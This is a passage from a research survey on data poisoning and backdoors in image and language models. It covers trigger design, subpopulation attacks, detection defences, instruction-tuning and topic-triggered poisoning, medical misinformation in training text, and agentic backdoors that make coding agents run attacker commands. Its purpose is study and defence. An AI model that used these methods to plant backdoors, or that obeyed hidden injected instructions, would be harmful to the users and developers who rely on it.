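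The largest image network in this study had only 45 million parameters, so the trend that Gupta and colleagues found for natural groups may not continue at the scale of current language models. Studies of other kinds of poisoning in large language models have had mixed results. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2025) found that larger models picked up harmful behaviour from poisoned data faster, across 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) used poison without a trigger to make models favour one of 30 public figures. It worked for more of the figures on larger models, though its strength varied unpredictably between figures. In *Poison Pills Preprints*, by contrast, larger models were somewhat more resistant to false facts planted in their training data, and pruned or distilled models were more vulnerable. For backdoors, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs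 Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found little difference between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters.

### Newer tests

A training method meant to help minority groups can also help an attacker. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, attacked a ResNet-18 that classified pictures of birds as land birds or water birds. Few of the water birds appeared against a land background, and networks tend to misclassify such rare combinations. Just Train Twice, a method for correcting this, trains one model, then trains a second on a dataset that repeats the training examples the first got wrong many times over.

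The researchers poisoned 2% of the training set with relabelled pictures from the largest groups. Just Train Twice selected 98.2% of the poisons for repetition, compared with 94.6% of the rarest genuine group and 4.8% of the largest groups. Accuracy on the attacked group fell by 31.4% in relative terms, but by 0.8% when the researchers kept the poisons in the training set and prevented the method from repeating them. The amplified attack was hard to hide, because overall accuracy was 66.0% when the poisons were repeated and 90.8% when they were not.

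Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also proved that methods that select examples by their loss have difficulty avoiding this confusion. If an attacker copies members of the group that the first model classifies most confidently and gives them the opposite label, the copies have a higher expected loss than any genuine group. Under some assumptions about how much the losses vary, a cut-off low enough to select the minority examples will therefore usually select the poisons too. Some poisoning filters make the opposite mistake and remove genuine minority examples because they look like poison.

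*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) flipped 48 training labels, 0.5% of the total, from "truck" to "car", and the resulting classifier labelled 95.7% of trucks as cars. Trucks made up about 3% of the data, so the attack could have lowered overall accuracy by nearly 3 points, but the reported figure was 87.6% both before and after it. Natural variation between training runs may have hidden the loss, or the clean model may have recognised few of the trucks.

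Researchers have also applied subpopulation poisoning to medical imaging and language models. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) relabelled chest X-rays that showed pneumonia as "no finding" so that a diagnostic model would miss the disease in a chosen group of patients. It targeted 17 groups, defined by sex and age, one at a time. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) poisoned the examples that teach a language model to follow instructions, to link African American Vernacular English to harmful associations. The study calls the dialect a "latent trigger", but the attacker does not have to insert it, because it is already present in the text of people who write in the dialect.

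## What separates a trigger from an ordinary feature

An attacker has to decide which inputs the model should get wrong and which it should keep getting right so that nobody notices. Jagielski and colleagues compare attacks on this basis. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of ordinary inputs. The attacker wants errors on one distribution, $\mathcal{D}_{targ}$, and unchanged behavior on another, $\mathcal{D}_{clean}$. In attacks without a trigger, $\mathcal{D}_{targ}$ is the part of $\mathcal{D}$ that the filter function F selects, and $\mathcal{D}_{clean}$ is the rest. For a backdoor, $\mathcal{D}_{targ}$ is $\text{Pert}(\mathcal{D})$, the distribution of ordinary inputs with the trigger added, and $\mathcal{D}_{clean}$ is all of $\mathcal{D}$.

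Only a backdoor attack can succeed without changing the model's output on any ordinary input. In the other attacks, each success is an error on an ordinary input, so a large enough evaluation could catch it. The last row of the table covers semantic triggers, which are features that also occur without tampering.

| Attack | Control of labels | Access to test inputs | Inputs affected | Visibility in validation |
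|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability attack | Needed for label flipping | Not needed | All | Large fall in accuracy |
| Targeted poisoning | Not needed with clean-label methods | Not needed | One or a few, chosen in advance | At most one error per target |
| Subpopulation attack | Needed when the poison is relabelled examples | Not needed | A natural group, including new members | Small fall, depending on the group's size |
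| Backdoor, artificial trigger | Not needed with clean-label methods | Needed | Any input that the attacker can alter | None, apart from side effects |
| Backdoor, semantic trigger | Not needed with clean-label methods | Optional | Any input with the feature | Small fall, depending on how common the feature is |

### The attacks on one road-sign model

Suppose a developer trains a model to recognise road signs, using photographs from many contributors, and tests it on 10,000 other photographs. Of these, 100 show stop signs partly covered in snow, 10 show a certain advertisement, and none shows a sign with a yellow sticker.

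An availability attacker gives random wrong labels to training images of every kind of sign. If this raises the error rate by 5 percentage points, the model makes 500 more mistakes on a test set of 10,000 images. An attacker who uses targeted poisoning picks one photograph of a stop sign and makes the model classify it as a speed limit sign. This adds at most one mistake on the test set, and none if the photograph isn't in it.

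In a subpopulation attack, the attacker adds images of snowy stop signs labelled "speed limit" to the training data. If the test set has 10,000 images, including 100 snowy stop signs, a 50-point rise in the error on those signs means 50 more mistakes and lowers overall accuracy by half a point. The attack works on snowy signs the attacker has never seen, but not on signs without snow. A backdoor attacker uses a yellow sticker as the trigger. This causes no extra mistakes on the test set and works in any weather, but somebody has to put the sticker on the sign.

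*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical attack that makes cars read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. Every billboard carrying the advertisement would then set off the backdoor. With adversarial examples, the attacker would have to visibly alter hundreds of billboards to get the same effect. If 10 of 10,000 test photographs show the advertisement and the model misreads them all, accuracy falls by only a tenth of a percentage point.

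In general, if a share w of ordinary inputs belongs to the target group, the error there rises by T points and the error elsewhere rises by C points, then

$$\text{rise in overall error} = wT + (1 - w)C.$$

In the snowy-sign example, losing only half a point of accuracy on the other 99% of inputs would double the total loss. If a trigger never occurs naturally, w is zero, and validation can detect only the side effects in C, such as the bomb-sticker network's lost accuracy on speed-limit signs.

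### Planted triggers that occur naturally

Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced semantic backdoors in federated learning, where many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data and a server averages the results. Their attacker submits manipulated parameters, which gives more power than poisoning data alone. In CIFAR-10, the triggers were green cars (30 images), cars with racing stripes (21) and cars in front of striped walls (12). A backdoored model classified these cars as birds in unaltered pictures. The attacker could also choose a feature that nobody else would supply, such as an unusual hat, to keep control of when the backdoor operates.

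In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) write X for the ordinary inputs and X* for those that set off the backdoor. With an artificial pixel pattern, the two sets do not overlap. With a semantic trigger, X* is a subset of X, and it has to be small because the attacker's labels contradict the correct ones there. In that case, a function that returns 1 on X* and 0 elsewhere is also the filter function of a subpopulation attack. Jagielski and colleagues therefore count the attack on green cars as an example of FeatureMatch.

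Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov demonstrated this with film reviews. Their attacker tampers with the code that computes the training loss, so that during training it inserts the name of the director Ed Wood into reviews and labels them positive. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 91.4% to 91.3%, a difference of about five reviews in a test set of 5,000. The model classified 98% of reviews containing the name as positive, up from 53%. Some of the reviews it got wrong were real ones whose writers had mentioned Wood to show how bad another film was.

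Reviews that contain a particular name are a natural group, but anyone can also add the name to a different review and change its classification. This helps distinguish semantic backdoors from other subpopulation attacks. An attacker can add a name or a car colour to a new input, but membership in a cluster of similar faces is hard to add because it depends on many features at once. The distinction is one of degree, since an attacker could also spray snow on a stop sign.

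An attacker can sometimes plant a trigger by relabelling genuine photographs, without editing any of them. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched ImageNet and Open Images, another large photograph collection, for objects that often appear beside others. They drew each dataset as a graph in which two classes are connected if they share images, and looked for well-connected classes. In Open Images, for example, jeans appear with skateboards, guitars and motorcycles. If an attacker gives every picture that includes jeans the same target label, jeans become the trigger. A pencil on a table could work in the same way, as ordinary file paths can for language models.

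### Triggers that nobody planted

A model trained without an attack can also have features that work like triggers. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, took 20 known backdoor attacks and searched for triggers of the same forms in 56 models downloaded from the internet. They found 315 such triggers, with at least one in every model. In one ImageNet network, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made it assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. In a film review classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the classification of 90% of the test reviews. The researchers attributed these triggers mainly to the composition of the training data.

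One definition of a backdoor vulnerability has four conditions: the model is accurate on ordinary inputs, the trigger causes a misclassification, the same transformation works on most inputs, and a person would still recognise the original class. None of these conditions depends on how the vulnerability arose, so a trigger can occur naturally, and an attacker who finds one doesn't need to poison the training data. Natural triggers defined this way closely resemble adversarial examples. The main difference is that the same natural trigger has to work on many inputs.

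Planting a trigger still lets the attacker choose what it looks like and make it reliable. The best evidence on reliability comes from TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA that tested methods for detecting backdoored models. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe optimising patches against the programme's road-sign models. They excluded patches that reproduced a planted trigger, and the rest worked about equally well on clean and backdoored models. None of the remaining patches that matched the planted triggers in size and position succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always succeeded.

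That gap may not hold for other models. The patch that Tao and colleagues found in an ImageNet network scored well above 80%, and the TrojAI team had trained many of its models to resist adversarial examples, a process that probably weakened their natural triggers. Even a weak natural trigger could be useful. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies aerial photographs and has learned to associate playing fields with schools. An army could build a soccer field on its base so that the model classifies the base as a school.

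### Why no test works without assumptions

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that an algorithm cannot separate planted triggers from natural features without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and kept the label "cat". A network trained on these pictures tended to classify other things as cats when someone added a hat. They also got a comparable effect without changing the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ordinary ImageNet network classify the picture as a tennis ball.

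The argument is strong in the case of the hats. Someone who likes photographs of cats in costume could innocently collect a dataset very similar to the poisoned one. If the two datasets were identical, an algorithm given only the data would have to classify both the same way, and it would be wrong about one of them.

The tennis ball is a less convincing example of a backdoor. ImageNet gives each picture one label even if it shows several objects, so "tennis ball" is arguably a correct answer for a picture that contains one.

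Khaddaj and colleagues support their claim with examples, not with a proof of the kind that exists for certain cryptographic backdoors. The examples show that some triggers look exactly like ordinary features, so no detector can work on every possible trigger. They do not show that most attacks are undetectable. A person who knows road signs can reject the label "speed limit" on a picture of a stop sign without deciding whether the sticker on the sign is natural. A developer may also know who contributed a picture and when, which may not be apparent from the picture itself.

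Existing defences rely on assumptions that are often unstated. Some assume that poisoned examples lie apart from clean ones in feature space, or that the trigger is small. Others assume that poison does not help the model classify clean examples, but correctly labelled poison can. Defences that guarantee resistance to a limited amount of poison require useful natural features to be more common than the poison. This requirement can fail even without an attacker, because many useful features are rare.

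### Searching for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption: the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature φ as a function that returns 1 for images that have it and 0 for the rest. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average output of models on an image with the feature when exactly k other images with it are in the training set. The output here is the margin by which a model favours the image's label. The feature's strength is the effect of one more example:

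$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

The assumption is tied to the attack's success. Without poison, nothing in the training set connects the trigger with the target label, so $g_\phi(0)$ is low. If the attack succeeds, the output is high with all p poisons in the training set, so the strength must be high somewhere between 0 and p.

Their detection algorithm estimates strength without knowing what the trigger is:

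1. Train 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the training set.
2. For each training image z, fit a linear formula that predicts the networks' output on z from which images were in their training sets. The formula gives every image i a weight $w_{z,i}$, its influence on z.
3. Look for a group G of images that influence one another more than the other n − |G| images influence them, by maximising
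$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{z \in G}\left(\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} w_{z,i} - \frac{1}{n-|G|}\sum_{i \notin G} w_{z,i}\right).$$
4. Repeat the search from 1,000 random starting groups for each of several group sizes, swapping images in and out as long as the score improves.
5. Remove the 10% of images that appear most often in the resulting groups, giving small groups more weight, and train a new network on the rest.

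Khaddaj and colleagues proved that if the trigger is sufficiently stronger than every other feature of the same size and the linear formulas are accurate enough, the highest-scoring group is exactly the set of poisoned images. Finding that group exactly takes too long, so the search in step 4 is an approximation that the proof does not cover.

The new defence was tested on CIFAR-10 with eight poisoned training sets, four dirty-label and four clean-label. Accuracy on triggered images ranged from 11% to 76% without a defence and from 83% to 85% after filtering. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. An earlier defence, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, did slightly better in six of the eight cases, but in one of the others its accuracy on triggered images was 71%, compared with 85% for the new defence.

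The assumption failed at first in one case, where 5% of the images were poisoned. Half of the training set contained so many poisoned images that adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training the networks on 30% of the data instead solved the problem. The trigger's strength has to be high at the number of poisoned images in those smaller training sets, but the attack's success guarantees only that it is high at some number. A defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate might have to try several training-set sizes and train 100,000 networks for each.

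The filter also removes 10% of the images when none are poisoned. It would then tend to remove images with strong natural features, such as the researchers' example of a rare dog breed.

### Comparing a trigger with the target class

Natural triggers also cause false alarms in scanners that inspect a trained model. These scanners search for a small patch that makes the model classify images from a victim class as a target class, and report a backdoor if they find such a patch. In some TrojAI rounds, at least half of the teams' best detectors wrongly flagged as many as 14% of the clean models, although natural triggers may not have caused all of these errors.

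*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) checks whether a patch found by a scanner is a planted trigger or a natural one. In one example, a 25×25-pixel patch resembling the eye and beak of a junco, a small bird, made a clean ImageNet network classify 78% of hummingbirds as juncos. The patch works because it contains features that normally distinguish juncos from hummingbirds. EX-RAY therefore treats a trigger as natural if it consists largely of features that separate the two classes, and as planted otherwise.

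To find those features, EX-RAY uses a few clean images of each class. Let g(x) be the activations of one hidden layer and h the rest of the network. EX-RAY looks for the smallest mask M, with a value between 0 and 1 for each neuron or group of neurons, that satisfies

$$h(M \cdot g(x_T) + (1-M) \cdot g(x_V)) = T$$
$$h(M \cdot g(x_V) + (1-M) \cdot g(x_T)) = V.$$

Swapping the masked activations between the two images thus swaps the network's answers. The condition has to hold in both directions because a patch can work by suppressing features of the victim class as well as by adding features of the target class. EX-RAY computes one mask, $M_1$, for V and T, and another, $M_2$, for images of V with and without the patch. It calls the trigger natural if the masks overlap enough:

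$$\sum \min(M_1, M_2) > \beta \min\left(\sum M_1, \sum M_2\right)$$

Here β is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the masks don't overlap enough, EX-RAY also tests whether each mask works in place of the other.

Liu and colleagues added this check to the ABS scanner and ran it on 552 clean TrojAI models and 276 with planted polygon triggers. False alarms fell from 218 to 19, but the number of backdoored models detected also fell, from 254 to 198. The check is therefore useful for screening mostly clean models, but a poor choice when missing a backdoor is unacceptable.

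One of the missed triggers was a red polygon. The signs in the target and victim classes happened to have different border colours, one red and the other white, so the planted trigger resembled a natural difference between the classes. *Narcissus*, which computes a trigger to point towards the target class, should cause the same difficulty, though Liu and colleagues did not test it. They did train a backdoored network to give triggered images activations like those of the target class. EX-RAY could still flag this network, but at the strongest attack setting that left the network usable, it also flagged 65% of the 20 clean networks. The backdoored network's accuracy on clean images was 82% at that setting, down from 89% at the weakest.

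Retraining also affected planted and natural triggers differently. Liu and colleagues retrained five backdoored and five clean CIFAR-10 networks to ignore the patches that a scanner had found, then scanned them again. The average patch needed to cause a misclassification became about five times as large for planted triggers and 2.3 times as large for natural ones. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points in the clean networks and 1.0 in the backdoored ones. Ten networks are a small sample, but the result fits their explanation that some natural triggers reflect real similarities between classes, which a network cannot unlearn without getting worse at distinguishing those classes.

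## Triggers and trigger-free poisoning in text models

Feature collision, gradient matching and *Narcissus* don't carry over directly to text because they rely on many tiny pixel changes. An attacker can change a pixel's brightness from 100 to 104 without anyone noticing, but text has no equivalent. A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token in a fixed table. An attacker can swap one token for another but can't change a token's numbers slightly, because the result wouldn't match any token in the table.

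A change to a text is also easier to notice. A meaningless word in the middle of a film review looks odd to a reader, and software can flag it because a language model gives it a very low probability. According to *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024), subtler triggers, such as a writing style, are harder to spot but less effective than triggers made of particular words.

One advantage for text attackers is that a spammer or reviewer writes the whole input, so the trigger reaches the model exactly as typed, whereas a sticker on a road sign has to work at different distances and in different light.

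### Inserted sentences

Dai and Chen (2019) made one of the first backdoor attacks on a text classifier in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*. They attacked a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that processes a text word by word and keeps a running summary. They trained it on 10,000 IMDB film reviews and tested it on another 10,000. To create the backdoor, they inserted a bland sentence about having watched the film into some negative reviews and relabelled them as positive.

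The attacker inserted the trigger sentence at a random point, sometimes in the middle of another sentence, so the network learned to respond to it anywhere. At test time, the attacker could then put it where it read naturally. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent for trigger sentences of three lengths, averaged over five runs.

| Poisoning rate | 5 words | 10 words | 15 words |
|---|---|---|---|
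| 0.5% | 57.5 | 72.6 | 78.4 |
| 1% | 82.0 | 90.3 | 95.5 |
| 2% | 96.8 | 98.2 | 98.3 |
| 5% | 98.6 | 99.7 | 99.4 |

Accuracy on clean reviews was 84.5% without poison and between 83.5% and 84.4% with it. Dai and Chen's abstract gives a success rate of around 95% at a poisoning rate of 1%, but only the longest trigger sentence reached that. They also don't report how often the clean network classified the same triggered reviews as positive. Since that network got about 15% of clean reviews wrong, some of the successes at the lowest poisoning rate were probably ordinary mistakes.

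### Rare words in pretrained weights

Many developers fine-tune a language model that someone else has pretrained on a large text corpus. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, planted backdoors in BERT that survived fine-tuning even when the user retrained every layer. The latent backdoors for image networks had survived only when the user kept some layers frozen.

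Their triggers were two-letter strings that hardly ever occur in ordinary text, so the backdoor would seldom be set off by accident. Because these strings also seldom appear in the user's data, fine-tuning leaves their embeddings almost unchanged, whereas it would soon overwrite a backdoor tied to a common word.

Fine-tuning can still weaken the backdoor by changing the rest of the network. Let $L_P$ be the loss on triggered texts with the target label and $L_{FT}$ the loss that the user will minimise. One fine-tuning step with learning rate η changes the first loss by approximately

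$$-\eta \, \nabla L_P \cdot \nabla L_{FT}.$$

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, this number is positive, and the user's training undoes some of the attacker's. The attacker therefore adds a penalty for such conflicts and minimises

$$L_P + \lambda \max(0, -\nabla L_P \cdot \nabla L_{FT}),$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Witches' Brew also aligns two gradients, but there the aim is for training to strengthen the attack, while here it is enough that training does no harm to it. Before this optimisation, Kurita and colleagues gave the trigger words a head start by replacing their table entries with the average entry of ten words that signal the target class, such as "great" for a positive review.

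The next table compares the full method with plain poisoning, in per cent. In rows marked "Same", the attacker had the user's fine-tuning data. The other rows use a different dataset for a similar task. The clean score is accuracy for sentiment and the F1 score, averaged over the classes, for toxicity and spam. F1 combines the share of a class that the model finds with the share of its detections that are right. Clean models scored 92.9 on sentiment, 80.2 on toxicity and 99.0 on spam.

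| Task | Attacker's data | Success, plain | Clean score, plain | Success, full method | Clean score, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Same | 100 | 91.5 | 100 | 92.3 |
| Sentiment | IMDB reviews | 14.5 | 83.1 | 100 | 92.2 |
| Toxicity | Same | 99.2 | 78.3 | 100 | 79.3 |
| Toxicity | Jigsaw comments | 74.2 | 81.2 | 96.7 | 80.7 |
| Spam | Same | 97.1 | 41.0 | 57.8 | 98.8 |
| Spam | Lingspam emails | 97.3 | 41.0 | 60.5 | 68.8 |

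Plain poisoning also reached 100% on sentiment when the attacker used Yelp or Amazon reviews instead, so the IMDB row overstates the full method's advantage. Spam was the hardest task. Plain poisoning ruined the filter, and the full method got at most about 60% of spam through, even with 30 trigger words in each email. Kurita and colleagues suspect that the signs of spam in these emails are too strong for a few odd words to outweigh.

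The attack's success also depended on the user's training settings. With a higher learning rate and smaller batches, the full method's success rate on sentiment fell to between 50% and 63%, and plain poisoning's fell to between 10% and 40%. Clean accuracy also fell by about two points.

The last experiment used the names of five technology companies as triggers. The model classified every negative review that mentioned one of them as positive, and its clean accuracy was 92%. A company could use such a backdoor to improve its measured reputation, since customers would supply the trigger by naming the company in their reviews. A company name is a semantic trigger, like the film director's name in the attack by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov.

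### Sentence structure

A trigger can be a grammatical pattern instead of added text. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) used a subordinate clause followed by a comma and the main clause. A paraphrasing model rewrote the chosen training sentences to fit this pattern, so "The film drags after an hour" might become "when an hour has passed, the film drags". The attacker then gave the rewritten sentences the target label.

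Qi and colleagues tested this on film reviews, offensive posts and news stories. With 20% of the training data poisoned, the attack on BERT succeeded between 98.2% and 99.9% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.3 points. An LSTM was somewhat harder to attack, and the success rate on film reviews was 93.1%. They traced this difference to how well each network represents grammar. A simple classifier that used BERT's features could tell restructured sentences from ordinary ones 96.6% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the LSTM's features. They suggest that more capable models may be more susceptible to backdoors because they learn abstract features more easily.

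The attack also works better when the pattern is rare. On film reviews, a structure already found in 32% of the training sentences gave a success rate of 88.9%, while one found in 0.01% gave 96.9%. A common pattern appears in many genuine examples with other labels, which counteract the poisoned ones.

Qi and colleagues tested whether people would notice poisoned sentences by mixing 40 of them with 160 normal ones and asking annotators which a machine had altered. The published F1 scores imply that the annotators caught about 2 of the 40 when the trigger was the sentence's structure. They caught 29 when the trigger was inserted words and about 38 when it was an inserted sentence.

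This test favored the attacker because it presented sentences one at a time. The film-review training set has 6,920 sentences, so a structure with a frequency of 0.01% occurs in about one of them. After poisoning, almost 1,400 sentences have it, all with the same label. Anyone who thought to count sentence structures would notice the difference immediately.

Later attacks used other properties of the text as triggers. *Turn the Combination Lock* (2021) reports success rates near 100% with a learned combination of synonym substitutions. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes an attack that rewrites text in the style of the Bible or of poetry and succeeds more than 90% of the time. Researchers still test defences against the early designs. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) tests its defence on rare words, a fixed phrase and the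 sentence structure from *Hidden Killer*.

### Models that write their answers

A backdoored text generator can produce anything the attacker has taught it to write, whereas a backdoored classifier can only give a wrong label. Attackers can poison text generators during instruction tuning, a stage of post-training in which developers train a pretrained model on pairs of instructions and good answers. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) reports that these pairs usually come from existing datasets, answers written by people, and answers generated by other language models. The risk is greatest when the data come from human annotators or open collections.

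Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, showed that a contributor to an instruction-tuning dataset can cause the model to produce bad output when a chosen phrase appears in the input. This also works on tasks for which the attacker supplied no examples, because the model uses the same parameters for all tasks. An image classifier has only one task, so a backdoor in it cannot spread to others in this way.

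Wan and colleagues mostly measured tasks with a right answer, such as judging sentiment. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) instead attacked models that answer open-ended questions, which have no correct label. This makes the distinction between dirty-label and clean-label poison harder to draw. A description of a politician that mentions only failures may be accurate in every sentence, so a checker looking for errors would have no reason to reject it.

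### Topics as triggers

Virtual prompt injection, introduced by Yan and colleagues, uses a topic as the trigger. The attacker wants the model to answer every question on the topic as if it came with a hidden instruction, for example to describe a certain politician negatively. The attacker gives another language model questions on the topic together with the instruction, then adds the questions and the slanted answers, without the instruction, to the victim model's training data. The victim model learns to give slanted answers to ordinary questions about the politician.

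Anyone who asks about the topic sets off the backdoor, so the attacker doesn't need access to the prompts. In the terms of subpopulation attacks, the filter function F returns 1 for every prompt on the topic. Jagielski and colleagues' attack on clusters of film reviews also targeted a natural group of texts, but it could only flip the label, and the reviews in a cluster did not have to share a subject that a person could name.

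*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) compared topic triggers with special tokens in more than 1,000 evaluations. It calls token triggers "syntactic", although *Hidden Killer* uses that word for sentence structure. The attacker in this study is the model's builder, who wants to spread a biased view of a person or company and shares the model on a site such as Hugging Face. This attacker can poison any share of the fine-tuning data, whereas earlier studies mostly poisoned 5% or less to avoid alerting an honest builder.

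The comparison covered two attacks with special tokens. EmbedX tunes the token's entry in the embedding table, and the Composite Backdoor Attack requires several trigger words in different parts of the prompt. Virtual prompt injection and two attacks built on standard fine-tuning methods used only the topic. One of those methods learns from example answers, and the other from pairs of better and worse answers. In some runs, the researchers joined the biased answer to an ordinary one, hoping to entangle the bias with the model's normal abilities so that removing one would damage the other.

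Both kinds of trigger produced the intended bias and largely preserved the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Topic triggers were generally better at making answers negative, but neither kind worked well for making them positive. The two defences that Das and colleagues tried reduced the bias, but either made the model substantially worse or required a lot of computation.

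The MMLU result matters under the experiment's assumption that a user will judge the model by such a test. A general knowledge exam has few or no questions about any one politician, so it misses the bias, just as a validation set of images without stickers misses a backdoor triggered by a sticker. But the experiment is weaker evidence about outsiders who can only add a few examples to someone else's data, since its attacker ran the entire fine-tuning process.

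### False statements in the training text

An attacker may also want a model to repeat something false to everyone who asks. This requires no trigger, and the attacker can plant the false text in pretraining data, much of which developers collect from the open web.

Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated a poisoning attack on The Pile, a popular public dataset for training language models. They replaced some of its text with medical misinformation and compared models trained on the result with models trained on the original. They attacked some medical terms and kept others as controls. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens, or one in 100,000, was enough to make a model more likely to spread medical errors. At that rate, harmful completions rose by 4.8%, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical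 Practice*, a review.

That is a modest rise compared with the near-perfect success rates of many backdoors, but the figures are not quite comparable because backdoor success rates count only inputs that contain the trigger. A backdoor attacker also decides when the behaviour appears, whereas here the extra errors can reach any patient or doctor who asks about the subject, with no unusual phrase in the question to warn them.

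The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on the open-source benchmarks that developers commonly use to evaluate medical language models. These benchmarks test medical knowledge, and a model that does well on exam questions can still write something dangerous in free text.

Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's answers instead of its training data. Their filter uses a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of accepted relationships such as which drug treats which disease. It compares the medical statements in an answer with the graph and flags those that the graph doesn't support. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of harmful content, and about one in five of its warnings were false. NYU Langone, the hospital system where some of the researchers work, says the check runs in nearly real time and might also catch errors unrelated to poisoning. The graph has to contain the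 relevant fact, so the filter suits medicine better than subjects without such a database. It also doesn't repair the poisoned model.

Someone who has the model file can plant false facts without any poisoned text. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes an attack that does this by changing 1.1% of a model's weights. The researchers tested it with 1,025 false biomedical statements, and the model maintained its performance on other biomedical tasks.

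### The supply chain in late 2026

Backdoors have become more dangerous as language models have become agents that run commands on their users' computers. *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 Microsoft report by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, warns that attackers can hijack a coding agent through post-training by poisoning either datasets or checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's parameters. Both methods can let the attacker run commands on the victim's machine (remote code execution).

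A scan for malicious code would miss a poisoned checkpoint, as it would a BadNet, because the model has only learned what Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls a "conditional instruction".

Attackers can also reach the training data less directly, through agents. Developers often train one agent on records of another agent's work on websites and with software tools. An attacker can hide instructions on a web page that the first agent visits. If that agent follows them, its harmful actions enter the records that the second agent learns from. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes tests of three entry points in the agent supply chain. In the simplest, an attacker contributes poisoned examples to an open dataset that developers trust.

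### Laboratory demonstrations and attacks in use

The evidence that poisoning can make an agent act against its user comes from laboratory experiments. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) reports the first pretraining attack that makes an agent run an attacker's commands. Models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained from scratch on text that was 0.1% poison, then turned into command-line agents with clean data. The attack succeeded most often on the largest model, about 92% of the time.

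Another demonstration, Lazarus, uses no poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can backdoor a capable agent. According to TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code*, Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos looked for rarely active neurons and changed their weights so that the neurons respond to a trigger and force particular tokens into the output. Anthropic's Claude worked out much of the technique on its own.

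TechRadar describes a test in which the edited agent spent three turns repairing a web server as instructed. The server then returned an ordinary connection error, which was the trigger, and the agent downloaded and ran an outside script. The attacker did not have to type anything, because such errors occur during normal work. But the attack requires write access to the weights, and anyone with the original file can find the edits by comparing it with the edited one.

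Criminals have also attacked the software around the models. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* that two malicious releases of Microsoft's agent-framework package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, stole login credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud and GitHub's build system. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses an add-on that posed as Anthropic's coding tool and gave attackers lasting remote access to the computer. Both attacks used conventional malware and changed neither a model nor its training data, although the headlines use the words "poisoned" and "backdoor".

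This fits the view in *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a guide for clinicians, that data poisoning is often not the most pressing danger. For systems that retrieve documents or act as agents, the guide treats instructions hidden in a web page or clinical note that the model processes during use as a greater concern. An attacker who can get an agent to follow such instructions has little need to wait for the next training run.

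The lack of known poisoning attacks on deployed language models is only weak evidence that none has happened. Banerjee, a writer on AI policy, points out that victims of sabotage are reluctant to publicise it and attackers have no reason to. A victim would also have nothing to report if the backdoor's trigger had not yet appeared.

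## How many poisoned examples are needed and what survives later training

The attacks described so far used poisoning rates from 50%, in one BadNets experiment, down to 0.001%, when Alber and colleagues replaced training text with medical misinformation. For backdoors, recent theory and experiments suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, and that this number can be small.

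### One poisoned example in a linear model

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample* that one poisoned example is enough to plant a backdoor in the simplest models, those for linear classification and linear regression. Their attacker adds one labelled example to the training set and can later add a trigger to inputs. The attacker doesn't see the other training data, but knows the training method, the number of examples n and an upper limit R on their length (the square root of the sum of an example's squared coordinates).

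A linear classifier with weights w assigns an input x to one of two classes, labelled +1 and −1, according to the sign of w·x. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C \sum_i \max(0, 1 - y_i \, w \cdot x_i).$$

The first term keeps the weights small. The second penalises every example that is not on the correct side of the boundary with a margin of at least 1, and C sets the balance between the two.

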